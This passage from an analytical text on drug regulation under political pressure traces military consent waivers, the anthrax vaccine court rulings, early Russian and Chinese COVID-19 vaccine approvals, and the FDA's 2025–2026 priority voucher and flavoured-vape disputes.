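The FDA had waived consent largely because the Pentagon promised to tell all the troops about the tablets' risks and benefits. The first air attacks began only about a week after the waiver, and the information did not reach everyone. The FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997) cited a Pentagon survey in which 47 per cent of respondents said they had received inadequate information. The agency later concluded that, as a result, some soldiers had taken the wrong amount or disregarded orders to take the tablets.

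The command in the Gulf let troops decline the botulinum vaccine, though the Pentagon had intended the waiver to make it compulsory. The command had too little vaccine for everybody, and its chief surgeon, General Robert Belihar, later said it made no sense to compel some troops when most would go without. It apparently did not tell the Pentagon that troops could decline until the fighting had stopped. The decision to let troops decline weakens the claim that compulsion was essential, though a few refusals matter less when most of the force is unprotected anyway.

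Once the vaccine became voluntary, the law required written consent, but the Pentagon could not produce any signed forms. Some veterans testified that they had received little information. The roughly 8,000 troops who got the vaccine therefore received it without a valid waiver or documented consent. After the war, the FDA learned that a military ethics board had at first recommended giving the vaccine only with consent. A second military board later approved it without that requirement.

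Commanders kept the list of vaccinated units secret because it might have revealed the plan of battle, and medics often made no entry in soldiers' permanent records. After the war, some veterans suspected that the tablets or vaccines had caused their unexplained illnesses. A presidential advisory committee found little hope of establishing who had received what, which made that suspicion harder to test.

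The Pentagon promised to do better, but in Bosnia it repeated some of the same mistakes with an investigational vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection. Auditors found no record of the vaccination in the permanent files of 141 of 588 recipients. In July 1997, the FDA told the Pentagon that it had no confidence in the department's current ability to meet its obligations when using investigational products.

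### Congress gives the decision to the president

Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to repeal the rule in 1996, arguing that the Gulf War had shown it was a mistake. The agency asked for comments the next year. In *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999), it reported that 119 of the 134 comments called for revoking the rule, while two, including one from the Pentagon, supported keeping it as written. A former Army officer pointed out that the armed forces are an enormous training organisation and could teach troops about such products early in their careers, before a war.

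In October 1998 Congress took the decision to waive informed consent away from the FDA. A year later the agency revoked its rule and wrote new criteria for the president to use. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 1107* show that the law has changed again since then.

| | FDA rule, 1990 | Statute, 1998 | Statute since 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can waive consent | FDA commissioner | President, in writing | President, in writing |
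| Who must ask | Assistant secretary of defence | Secretary of defence, in person | Secretary of defence, in person |
| Grounds | Consent not feasible, and withholding the product against the troops' interests | Consent not feasible, against the soldier's interests, or against national security | Consent against national security |
| Who must be told | Nobody outside the two departments | Troops before the first dose; congressional defence committees | Troops before the first dose; congressional defence committees |

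President Clinton added procedures in Executive Order 13139 of September 1999. The secretary of defence must estimate how likely the enemy is to use the weapon, and consult the FDA. The FDA commissioner then certifies whether the waiver request adequately addresses the agency's criteria, and the president's national security and science advisers give a joint opinion. Those criteria require the ethics board to include at least three members from outside the federal government, which might have prevented a repeat of the Pentagon's switch of boards in 1990.

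The 2004 amendment reduced the grounds for a waiver from three to one, but the two it removed were the ones for which the president had to apply the FDA's criteria. The statute sets no test for the remaining ground, national security. Clinton's order directs the president to consider the FDA's criteria there too, but a president can revoke an executive order.

### Was the anthrax vaccine investigational?

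In March 1998 the Pentagon began compulsory anthrax vaccination, and within months extended it to the whole force. It asked for neither consent nor a presidential waiver because it regarded the vaccine as fully licensed. The government had licensed the vaccine in 1970, and the label did not specify how a person might be exposed. Biological weapons would spread spores through the air, so the question was whether the licence covered inhaled anthrax.

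Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the evidence in *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003), his ruling on a suit by six service members and civilian workers. In 1985 a review panel found that the vaccine's effectiveness against inhaled anthrax was "not well documented", but the FDA had never finalised the proposed rule containing this finding. In 1995 the Army sent the manufacturer a plan to widen the licence, stating that the vaccine was "not licensed for aerosol exposure". The manufacturer applied to the FDA the next year, and the application was still pending in 2003.

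In March 1997 a Pentagon official asked whether the FDA objected to reading the anthrax vaccine's licence as covering inhaled anthrax. The FDA's lead deputy commissioner replied nine days later that this was "not inconsistent with the current label". The reply mattered because commanders could order troops to take the vaccine if it was licensed for this use, but otherwise the president would have to sign a waiver of informed consent.

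On 22 December 2003, Judge Sullivan ruled that the anthrax vaccine's original licence did not cover inhaled anthrax, and barred the Pentagon from vaccinating troops without consent unless the president waived the consent requirement. Just over a week later, the FDA issued a final rule declaring the vaccine safe and effective for that use, 18 years after proposing it. In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2004), Sullivan called the timing "arguably highly suspicious", but he lifted the injunction because the FDA had now ruled.

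The reprieve lasted until October 2004, when Judge Sullivan found that the FDA had not followed its own procedures. He struck down the rule and declared compulsory vaccination illegal without consent or a waiver (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2004)). According to *Judge OKs optional anthrax shots for troops*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, more than 1.3 million people had received the shots by the following spring. Hundreds of troops had refused, and the services had punished some of them or forced them out.

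Sullivan did not find that the vaccine was ineffective. After taking public comments, the FDA again declared it effective against inhaled anthrax in December 2005. The agency might have reached the same conclusion in 1998 if the Pentagon had waited for a formal decision.

### The first emergency use authorization

Instead of asking the president for a waiver, the deputy secretary of defence found in December 2004 that there was a significant potential for a military emergency involving anthrax. The health secretary declared an emergency on that basis in January, and the FDA issued an emergency use authorization (EUA) on 27 January 2005. The FDA announced in the Federal Register (2005) that this was the first use of the power.

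The Pentagon had a large part in this decision too. It determined that there was a potential emergency, which justified the authorization, and it chose which troops were at high enough risk to be offered the vaccine. But those troops could refuse, and in April Sullivan let vaccination resume on those terms. Even after the FDA's December 2005 finding, the services at first still let troops refuse without penalty, according to the Air Force's Air Education and Training Command.

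Congress had already dealt with refusals of emergency products in a separate law, 10 U.S.C. § 1107a. Only the president can waive the requirement to tell troops they may refuse, and only by finding in writing that complying is not in the interests of national security. The section doesn't require anyone to notify Congress. If there is no time to explain the product beforehand, the Pentagon may do so up to 30 days after the dose.

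This law kept COVID-19 vaccination voluntary for American troops from December 2020 until a vaccine was licensed in August 2021. President Biden could have ended the right to refuse sooner by signing a waiver, but he never did. Signing one would have made him personally responsible for compelling troops to take an unlicensed vaccine.

The right to refuse therefore protected troops for eight months, but it also gave the government another reason to want the licence quickly. The same incentive had appeared in the anthrax dispute. When Congress makes consent harder to waive, the Pentagon gains more if the FDA declares a product licensed.

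### Where the check came from

A drug company must persuade an agency it does not control before it can sell a product. With the military waivers, the same government wanted the products, gave them to its own employees and decided whether the law allowed it. The FDA did not always defer to the Pentagon, and its 1997 letter was harsh. But it sent that letter six years after the war, whereas it made its decisions in the Pentagon's favour within days or weeks.

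Effective resistance came from outside the executive branch. In 1991 the courts had only two vague words in the statute to apply, and they deferred to the FDA. By 2003 Congress had written a clear rule that required either the soldier's consent or the president's signature. Judge Sullivan could enforce it without second-guessing the military's judgment about the threat. Even so, the first injunction came nearly six years after the compulsory shots began.

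## When the government approves its own vaccine: Russia and China in 2020

The Pentagon had to ask another agency, and sometimes a judge, before it could give troops an unapproved vaccine. In the summer of 2020, Russia and China allowed people outside trials to get COVID-19 vaccines, mostly from state institutes and state companies, months before anyone knew whether they worked. The best-known of these vaccines later proved to protect people, and nothing like the Cutter accident followed. Britain and the European Union also moved fast that year, but they waited for results from the main trials.

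### Sputnik V

President Vladimir Putin ordered officials to shorten vaccine trials when the pandemic reached Russia, according to MPR News' *Russia clears virus vaccine despite scientific skepticism* (2020). The Gamaleya Institute, a state laboratory in Moscow, built its vaccine from two adenoviruses, which cause colds, and altered them to carry a coronavirus gene into human cells without multiplying there. Russia's sovereign wealth fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), paid for the work and promoted the vaccine abroad. The vaccine's name, Sputnik V, was chosen to recall the 1950s space race, according to Baraniuk's *Covid-19*.

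Russia's health ministry registered Sputnik V on 11 August 2020. Researchers had tested it on 76 volunteers, with no placebo group, and had published nothing. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies* lists the ministry among the vaccine's developers, so it was judging its own product. That day, Putin told ministers that the vaccine had "passed all necessary tests" and asked whether any other country had registered one (Interfax, 2020).

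The registration certificate was more restrictive than the president's announcement suggested. It allowed the vaccine only for a small number of people in vulnerable groups, such as medical staff and the elderly, and barred wide use until 1 January 2021, according to Science's *Russia's Approval of a COVID-19 Vaccine Is Less Than Meets the Press Release* (2020). Emergency rules from earlier in the pandemic let the ministry register the vaccine before the large trial. Svetlana Zavidova, head of an association of Russian clinical trial organisations, compared the procedure to the FDA's emergency use authorization (EUA). But the ministry had no independent advisory committee to consult. The day before the registration, Zavidova had asked the ministry to wait for a proper trial, warning that haste would not make Russia "a leader in this race".

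None of the 76 volunteers had a serious reaction, but this was weak reassurance, because a reaction affecting one recipient in 26 would still have had a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in the trial. Some specialists also worried about one of the two cold viruses, adenovirus 5, because in 2007 researchers had stopped a trial of an HIV vaccine that used it after finding that recipients were more likely to catch HIV. But Gamaleya had already used the same virus in an Ebola vaccine that Russia approved in 2017. Alexey Chumakov, a Moscow researcher, guessed there was a 20 per cent chance the new vaccine would make things worse.

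### The trial and the doubts about it

Gamaleya began recruiting for its main trial in Moscow on 7 September. On 11 November, two days after Pfizer's first result, it announced that Sputnik V was 92 per cent effective. *Science* reported that the claim met with "some outright guffaws". Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues published the full interim results in *The Lancet* in February 2021. They reported that they had randomly assigned 21,977 adults to vaccine or placebo in a ratio of three to one. In the analysis, 16 of the 14,964 vaccinated people and 62 of the 4,902 on placebo developed COVID-19, an efficacy of 91.6 per cent. RDIF, which was selling the vaccine, helped to pay for the trial.

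Baraniuk records an early complaint that the researchers counted cases from 21 days after the first dose, instead of after the second. They had not published their original plan, so outsiders could not tell whether they had chosen this measure before or after seeing results. In May 2021 a group of biostatisticians wrote to *The Lancet* about numerical inconsistencies and about efficacy figures that barely differed between age groups. Chance alone should have made those figures differ by several percentage points. Suppose that in one age group three of 3,000 vaccinated people fall ill, compared with 12 of 1,000 on placebo. Efficacy is then about 92 per cent, and one more case among the vaccinated cuts it to 89.

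Gamaleya's researchers replied that the inconsistencies were typing errors, since corrected, and that regulators had all the data they needed. In 2022, another group of statisticians repeated the objection about age groups and called for the release of individual patient data. Researchers in other countries later found that the vaccine gave good protection, so the doubts are more about the trial's exact figure than about the vaccine itself.

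### What foreign regulators could not find out

In March 2021 Brazil passed a law that let its states import vaccines that certain foreign regulators, including Russia's, had already approved. Anvisa, the national regulator, needed only to check the foreign regulator's technical report and could answer in seven working days. Several states applied to buy Sputnik V. But Anvisa director Campos (2021) found in *Voto Nº 120/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA* that the Russian certificate came without a report, and that none was available from any other authority that had approved the vaccine. Anvisa wrote to the Russian, Argentine and Mexican authorities and got no conclusive answers.

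It therefore had to judge the vaccine itself, within 30 days, from documents Gamaleya had filed for a separate application. The documents did not show that factory-made doses matched those in the trial. They also indicated that some of the adenovirus in the vaccine could multiply. Gamaleya allowed up to 1,000 such particles in a dose, while FDA guidance on gene therapies would allow about three. As at Cutter, a virus that should have been disabled was apparently still active. Adenoviruses usually give healthy people nothing worse than a cold, but they can be dangerous to people with weak immune systems.

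The five directors of Anvisa, Brazil's drug regulator, voted unanimously on 26 April to refuse imports of Sputnik V. Vilela (2021) reports in *Brazil drug regulator rejects import and use of Sputnik V* that Anvisa's inspectors had found faults at two Russian factories, including some that could affect sterility, and that the Russian government had refused to let them into Gamaleya.

RDIF denied that any batch contained virus able to multiply and called the decision political. It had some grounds for suspicion, since ClickOnDetroit's *Brazil regulator rejects Sputnik vaccine Russia cries foul* (2021) reports that the US health department wrote in its 2020 annual report that it had persuaded Brazil not to buy the Russian vaccine, although the American embassy denied applying pressure. But Anvisa was also resisting pressure from Brazilian governors who wanted the doses, and it based its objections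 largely on Gamaleya's own documents. In June it let six states import limited amounts for healthy adults.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the European Union, ran into similar gaps. In February 2021 it denied reports that it was already reviewing Sputnik V, saying it had received no application (EMA's *Clarification on Sputnik V vaccine in the EU approval process*). It began a review in March under its usual standards. Gamaleya then missed a 10 June deadline for clinical data, according to unnamed sources quoted in The Moscow Times (2021), though RDIF said it had supplied everything.

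The World Health Organization (WHO), whose listing many poorer countries rely on, inspected four manufacturing sites. In September one of its regional officials said it had suspended the process until one plant corrected its faults (RFE/RL's *WHO Suspends Approval Process For Russia's Sputnik Vaccine, Official Says*). The WHO planned new inspections for 7 March 2022 but postponed them after Russia invaded Ukraine, as The Financial Express reported in *WHO delays review of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine* (2022). Think Global Health's *How Russia's Invasion Shot Down Sputnik V* describes the delay as indefinite. The war explains why the review stalled in 2022, but the review was still unfinished before the invasion, a year after the *Lancet* paper.

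EU states may approve a vaccine on their own in an emergency, and Hungary approved Sputnik V in January 2021. Slovakia's government ordered two million doses. Its drug regulator would not endorse the first 200,000, saying they differed from the version described in *The Lancet* and that the maker had withheld about 80 per cent of the data. The dispute over the purchase contributed to the prime minister's resignation. The government still gave the vaccine to about 18,500 people, and returned most of the doses.

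### China's emergency approvals

In June 2020 China's military approved a vaccine for its own troops. CanSino had developed it with an institute of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, so the military was approving and using a vaccine it had helped develop. The vaccine had been tested in phase 1 and 2 trials with about 600 volunteers.

For civilians, the government relied on a vaccine law that had come into force in December 2019, before the pandemic. *COVID-19 Vaccination Strategy in China* explains that in a severe public health emergency the national health authority can propose emergency use of a vaccine, and the drug regulator then assesses whether to allow it for a limited time and a limited group. This procedure resembles an American EUA. Emergency use began on 22 July, but the public did not hear about it until a health official disclosed it on television on 22 August, according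 to *Willingness to receive future COVID-19 vaccines following the COVID-19 epidemic in Shanghai*. The government gave priority to medical staff, border officials and people who kept cities running.

The vaccines came from state-owned Sinopharm and privately owned Sinovac. By the end of November China had given more than 1.5 million doses (*The COVID-19 pandemic in BRICS*), enough for about 750,000 people at two doses each. On 30 December the regulator conditionally approved Sinopharm's vaccine for the public, based on interim results showing 79 per cent efficacy (*The Changing Acceptance of COVID-19 Vaccination in Different Epidemic Phases in China*). By then, hundreds of thousands of healthy people had probably taken an unproven vaccine in a country with very little COVID-19.

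China had few infections, which weakens the case for hurrying. The reasoning of Chaudhuri and colleagues implies that a country with few cases should require stronger evidence. Officials described emergency use as insurance against another outbreak. It may have helped workers travelling abroad, but few people at home were likely to be exposed to the virus that autumn.

### Regulators that waited for the results

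Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, 23 days after the company's first result and nine days before the FDA. It had been reading Pfizer's data as they arrived, and it used an emergency power to allow temporary supply. It authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine on 30 December, about a month after the health department formally asked for a review.

The EMA chose a conditional licence, which required more checks than Britain's temporary permission, and planned to decide on Pfizer's vaccine by 29 December. Britons and Americans were already getting vaccinated, and German ministers publicly pressed for a decision before Christmas. The agency then moved its meeting forward to 21 December, explaining that the company had just supplied data the agency had requested. The European Commission authorized the vaccine that day. Outsiders can't easily tell whether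 the data or the ministers did more to change the date. The main trial's results were already available, so the pressure could shorten the review by eight days at most.

| Vaccine and government | First permission in 2020 | Evidence at the time | Efficacy reported later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanSino, China | June, for troops | Phase 1 and 2 trials | 57.5% from one dose |
| Sinopharm, China | July | Main trials just beginning | 79% |
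| Sinovac, China | July | Main trials just beginning | 51% in Brazil, 83.5% in Turkey |
| Sputnik V, Russia | 11 August | 76 volunteers | 91.6% |
| Pfizer, Britain | 2 December | Main trial of 43,538 volunteers | About 95%, already known |
| Pfizer, European Union | 21 December | The same trial | About 95%, already known |

The efficacy figures are not a reliable way to rank the vaccines, because the trials studied different populations and defined cases differently. Sinovac's Brazilian trial, for example, enrolled health workers with heavy exposure and counted very mild illness as cases.

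### What the early approvals gained and cost

Russia gained little time by approving its vaccine early. On the day Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine, Putin announced that mass vaccination would start within days. Mass vaccination began on 5 December, three days before Britain's and almost four weeks before the general release date on the Sputnik V certificate. Factories had made few doses until then, and by early December about 60,000 doctors and nurses and more than 2,500 soldiers had received the vaccine outside the trial.

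If those 60,000 people faced the same risk as the trial's placebo group, the vaccine would have prevented about 700 cases of COVID-19 over a similar period. At one death per 100 cases, it would have prevented about seven deaths. Medical staff probably faced a higher risk, so the true benefit may have been several times larger. But a serious side effect in one recipient in 500 would have harmed 120 of the 60,000, and tests on 76 volunteers would very probably not have revealed it.

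The vaccines did protect people. A study in Mexico compared about 793,000 vaccinated adults with 4.8 million unvaccinated ones between December 2020 and September 2021:

| Vaccine | Reduction in hospital admissions | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 84% | 90% |
| Sputnik V | 81% | 88% |
| Sinovac | 74% | 80% |
| CanSino | 72% | 80% |

These people were not randomly assigned to vaccines, so the small differences mean little, but the large benefits from all four are hard to attribute to the lack of random assignment. Some commentators quoted by Baraniuk think the results vindicated Russia's decision. The good outcome is weak evidence for that, since even a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of failure usually succeeds. Russia also approved two other vaccines, EpiVacCorona and CoviVac, before large trials began. The evidence that EpiVacCorona protects anyone has remained much weaker.

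Registration damaged the trials less than critics had feared. Zavidova said in *Scientific American*'s "Russia's Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety" that it would be "very harmful" to other vaccine trials in Russia. Gamaleya's trial still recruited nearly 22,000 people before mass vaccination began. After that, volunteers in Moscow who suspected they were on placebo could get the real vaccine at a clinic, which made longer comparisons harder. The Chinese companies largely avoided this problem by running their main trials abroad, where the virus was more widespread.

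Exports brought prestige, though less than the early announcements implied. On the day of registration, RDIF's head said 20 countries had ordered more than a billion doses. Forbes Russia calculated in May 2021 that Russia had delivered about 8 per cent of the 205 million doses it had by then committed to export. China did better. *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* reports that more than 50 countries authorized Sinovac's vaccine and that the WHO listed the Sinopharm, Sinovac and CanSino vaccines from May 2021 onwards. China, too, had allowed its vaccines to be used before their main trials produced results, so early approval alone did not prevent a vaccine from being accepted abroad. Sputnik V's makers also failed to satisfy inspectors or supply the data foreign regulators asked for.

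In an online survey of 1,600 Russians in January 2021, 60 per cent opposed taking Sputnik V. By 10 February Russia had given about three doses per 100 people, and Britain had given almost ten times as many. A clinic in a shopping centre on Red Square offered a free ice lolly with each injection. Only about half of Russians were fully vaccinated by June 2022.

The registration was probably not the main source of Russians' distrust, since polls suggest that most already doubted a vaccine in July 2020, before it happened. Chinese volunteers surveyed late in 2020 were hesitant too, and researchers forecast from their answers that fewer than 53 per cent would be vaccinated within a year. China nonetheless gave more than 3.4 billion doses by October 2022, over two per person. Its government could organise vaccination and often press people into it, so the high uptake is weak evidence that people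 trusted the regulator.

Comparing these countries therefore can't separate the effect of early approval from other differences between them, including prior trust in the state, the amount of virus circulating, how well the factories worked, and whether journalists and scientists could safely criticise the government. It also can't show how Moscow or Beijing would have handled a failure. In the United States, the FDA revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine after 11 weeks, even though President Trump had promoted the drug. Neither Putin nor China's leaders ever had to decide whether to withdraw a vaccine that had failed a large trial after they had staked national prestige on it.

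## Which safeguards protected standards, and which gave way

Russia's health ministry helped develop Sputnik V and then registered it, with no independent committee to consult. American presidents have wanted products just as urgently, but reviewers, judges, senators and companies could each get in the way. On the third view of political pressure, politicians will always press an agency for what they want, so whether it bends its standard depends more on the rules and offices between politicians and reviewers than on how hard the politicians push.

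The FDA's decisions in 2020 support this view. President Trump pressed for hydroxychloroquine and for a vaccine, and the same legal test applied to both. In March, the FDA had set no public minimum for the evidence, and it authorized hydroxychloroquine nine days after Trump praised the drug. By October, it had a written minimum for vaccines, which it followed. The comparison is imperfect because large trials were under way by then and the vaccines easily exceeded the minimum.

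### How each safeguard works

**Evidence rules published beforehand** make later exceptions visible, because anyone can compare a decision with the rules. But the rules themselves can be inadequate, as the release rule for the polio vaccine was in 1955.

**Public advisory votes** make it awkward for officials to go against outside experts. But officials are still free to do so, and they choose the committee's members, the question it votes on and often whether it meets.

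Career staff who sign decisions take personal responsibility for them. A superior who wants a different result must sign instead, which leaves a record. In 2021 the FDA's leaders bypassed this safeguard by taking the Pfizer review away from the vaccine office.

A threat to resign works on a politician who needs the public to trust the product. But an official can carry it out only once, and the people the official was resisting then choose the successor.

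**Company pledges** work because an agency needs the maker's data to approve a product. The vaccine makers that pledged in 2020 feared that the public would refuse a rushed vaccine. A company that expects to gain from speed has no such reason to make a pledge.

Statutes are hard to change quickly, but vague ones give little protection. In the Gulf War, a law that required soldiers' informed consent unless it was "not feasible" did little to protect them. The later requirement that the president sign any waiver of consent did more.

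**Courts** can order an agency to stop, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case and the law is clear enough to enforce. A ruling can take years, as it did over the anthrax vaccine.

**Senate confirmation** lets senators question a nominee for commissioner and reject a bad one. A president can avoid the vote for months by using acting officials.

Having separate regulators in different countries makes it harder for one government to decide alone whether a technology is approved. Brazil's regulator refused Sputnik V because it could not get the data it needed. But a foreign approval can add to the pressure on a regulator. The White House summoned the FDA's commissioner on the day Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine.

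| Safeguard | Held | Gave way | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence rules | COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Aduhelm, 2021 | Good |
| Advisory votes | Boosters, September 2021 | Exondys 51, 2016; Aduhelm, 2021 | Mixed |
| Career staff who sign | Thalidomide | Pfizer licence, 2021; Elevidys, 2024 | Mixed |
| Threat to resign | No clear case | Resignations of 2021 followed the disputed decisions | Unproven |
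| Company pledges | COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Roche's promised studies of ddC | Mixed |
| Statutes | Soldiers' right to refuse, 2020–21 | Gulf War waivers, 1990–91 | Good if specific |
| Courts | Anthrax vaccine, 2003–04 | Gulf War waivers, 1991 | Good but slow |
| Senate confirmation | Hahn on vaccine guidance, 2020 | Hahn on plasma, 2020 | Unproven |
| Several regulators | Sputnik V in Brazil | Sputnik V in Hungary | Good |

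These scores rest on one or two cases each, and a strong safeguard may have deterred pressure that never became public. Still, the safeguards with better records are mostly those that the agency's own leaders don't control. A commissioner can rewrite guidance, replace advisers and find someone else to sign. If an agency has four safeguards that each fail half the time, all four will fail together in one case out of 16 on average when the failures are independent, but they can fail together half the time when one official controls them all.

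### Priority vouchers

Marty Makary became FDA commissioner in March 2025 and soon tested the agency's internal safeguards. That June he announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promises a company a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes the voucher as for companies "supporting U.S. national interests". A product must serve at least one of five priorities: a public health crisis, an innovative therapy, a large unmet medical need, domestic manufacturing, or affordability. Companies apply with a 350-word statement.

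Some of the time saved comes from starting the official review period later. According to FDA's *FAQs*, new voucher holders must send manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the full application. Reviewers also read parts of the application when they arrive, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines.

The criteria for choosing voucher drugs are harder to defend as science. In *Comments to the FDA about the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, the consumer group Public Citizen objects that a drug doesn't become safer or more effective because of where a company makes it. The FDA replies that it holds voucher drugs to the same approval standards as other drugs, and uses the priorities only to choose which drugs to review quickly. The programme's first approval was a domestically made antibiotic, which a country might well want to hurry.

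When the number of reviewers is fixed, moving one drug up the queue delays others. Suppose a team takes a month over each of ten drugs and moves the tenth to the front. That drug arrives nine months sooner, and each of the other nine arrives a month later. The total wait is the same, so patients gain only if the promoted drug does more good per month than the average of those it displaced. A company's agreement to cut prices is little evidence of that, except where a lower price would let many more patients have the drug.

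Price deals nonetheless mattered. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, reported that when the White House announced price cuts by Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, FDA staff rushed to vet vouchers for both companies in time for Trump's news conference. Makary had said that career staff would nominate the drugs, and some early choices came from them. Later, senior officials increasingly made the selections, and reviewers learned from GlaxoSmithKline that Vinay Prasad, head of the vaccine and biologics centre, had offered it a voucher.

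### Who would sign?

Congress created the FDA's other fast-review programmes but never authorised this one, so the FDA relies on its general authority to carry out the drug laws. Dan Troy, the agency's chief lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Perrone that the law gives a commissioner broad discretion over how to organise reviews. Michael Blum, a former FDA official, and Edward Rubin, a law professor, disagree in Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026). They argue that the programme may conflict with the ones Congress wrote, and that an agency must publish a draft of any binding rule and take comments before adopting it. It is hard to get a court to decide, because a company that has received a fast approval has no reason to sue.

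The officials who had to sign the approvals took the legal question seriously. George Tidmarsh, the director of the FDA's drug centre, declined to sign any approvals under the programme. He told the *New York Times* that the programme would "basically change the entire paradigm of the legal underpinnings of drug approvals". He resigned in November 2025 after a lawsuit over unrelated conduct.

His successor, Richard Pazdur, was the fourth person to lead the drug centre in 2025. He had worked at the FDA for 26 years and led its cancer centre. Lawrence (2025), in *Top drug regulator Richard Pazdur set to leave the FDA*, reported that Pazdur took the job on assurances of protection from political influence. Pazdur warned that the programme lacked transparency and might be illegal, and he filed to retire on 2 December, less than a month after his appointment. Sources told Lawrence that his reasons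 also included Makary and Prasad's involvement in drug reviews. Pazdur later called the emphasis on speed "sophomoric" and said the aim should be efficiency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026).

Sara Brenner, then the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, also declined to sign after looking into the law. The task of signing went to Mallika Mundkur, a deputy who worked under Prasad. The first voucher approval came on 9 December, a week after Pazdur gave notice. Three senior officials had objected to the programme or refused to sign its approvals, but this did not stop the approvals because the agency's leaders needed only one official who would agree to sign.

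Accounts differ on who then made the decisions. Perrone's sources described a vote by senior leaders in which the reviewers had no say. The FDA says its review council only gives advice and that the relevant centre decides as usual. The agency published its procedures in early 2026, after the programme's first approval, so the two accounts may describe different periods. According to a slide from February 2026, managers "may override pursuant to existing procedures".

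Some evidence suggests that the FDA skipped steps. Reviewers normally take 60 days to check that an application is complete. Lilly wanted them to take one week for its obesity pill, and they agreed on two weeks. A person involved told Perrone that important chemistry data seemed to be missing, and that a senior official said staff could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. This account rests on one anonymous source, but if it is right, the FDA relaxed its standard. Reviewers could still slow a drug down. The agency delayed two voucher drugs, partly over safety, after a patient taking one of them died. In February it rejected one of the two, a treatment for a rare blood disorder. Prasad had reportedly doubted that drug too, so its rejection doesn't show that reviewers could overrule their leaders.

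### The hearing of June 2026

The FDA held its first public hearing on its national priority vouchers on 4 June 2026, about a year after announcing them. BioSpace reported that patient, industry and trade groups asked for a pause. Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, objected to priorities outside the FDA's remit and to political appointees' dominant role. Companies that held vouchers praised the programme but found many details vague. Schiller (2026), in *Comments on the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, recommended keeping to clear rules for choosing and evaluating the drugs. That month Peter Stein, who had run the FDA's new drugs office, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

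By November the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers, none of them since Makary left in May, and had approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months early. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department denies this. According to Reuters, career scientists again oversee the timetables of the nine drugs still in the programme, and the council did not vet the two latest approvals.

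Troy had predicted something like this in January, saying, "If you live by the press release then you die by the press release." Because the programme did not depend on a statute or formal rule, Makary could start it quickly and his successors could stop it quietly. The objections in June may have helped to end it, but the awards had already stopped.

Staff losses weakened every other safeguard. A fifth of the staff at the FDA's drug centre left in about a year, and Public Citizen cites a count of 3,859 departures across the agency in 2025. When senior reviewers leave, the agency loses the experience, and often the standing, that let them resist pressure to approve.

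### Fruit-flavoured vapes

The dispute over fruit-flavoured vapes that ended Makary's tenure did not involve an emergency, and smokers could already buy authorized vapes in tobacco and menthol flavours. The FDA judges vapes under a separate test, which requires a company to show that its product benefits public health. In practice, this means that the product helps adult smokers quit without attracting teenagers.

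Glas, a small company in Los Angeles, applied to the FDA in 2021. According to Fortune (2026), FDA scientists authorized several of its flavours in February 2026, but a senior official who reported to Makary, the FDA commissioner, blocked the decision. On 5 May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump had rebuked Makary over the weekend for moving too slowly on flavoured vapes. Later that day, the FDA authorized four Glas products, including mango and blueberry. Makary resigned on 12 May. *FDA commissioner is set to resign after tumultuous tenure* (Lupkin, 2026) quotes a health official familiar with the agency's management who said his departure "came down to the fruit-flavored vape issue".

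The White House pushed the agency back towards what its scientists had decided about the products in February, so it did not simply overrule them. But the scientists may not have kept to the old standard themselves. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes an internal memo showing that smokers who used the fruit flavours were not significantly more likely to quit than those who used tobacco-flavoured vapes. Earlier makers of menthol vapes had shown such a difference. The memo's reason for excusing Glas was that its devices lock until the user proves their age, which made teenage use unlikely. That is a reasonable argument if the locks work, but it meant accepting weaker evidence of benefit to adults from Glas than its rivals had supplied.

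The staff had even less say over a wider change that month. The FDA surprised senior officials in its tobacco centre by posting guidelines that could let more unauthorized vapes and nicotine pouches onto the market, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

In August a federal appeals court overturned the FDA's refusals of more than 1.2 million flavoured products, finding that the agency's old standard amounted to a "de facto ban" and had been imposed unlawfully (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). Critics of the Glas decision were therefore partly defending a rule that the FDA had not been entitled to apply.

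### Pressure to refuse

Under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary, some political pressure worked against approvals, though economists who welcome such pressure mostly expect it to speed them up. Blum and Rubin write that FDA officials, without new data, overrode clinical reviewers to restrict COVID-19 vaccines for children and for adults under 65. Early in 2026 the agency refused to accept Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine for review, objecting to the comparison group in one study. It reversed that decision days later, after drug companies had begun to ask whether they could still predict what the agency would do.

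Tzield, a Sanofi diabetes treatment, met resistance from agency leadership even though it had a voucher. Public Citizen cites a memo in which an acting head of the drug centre described a predecessor repeatedly intervening in the review and overruling career staff. Sanofi asked to withdraw the drug from the programme.

Appointees can also resist pressure in one case and apply it in another. Brenner, who declined to sign the voucher approvals, had pushed for extra scrutiny of Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, according to the Associated Press article *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

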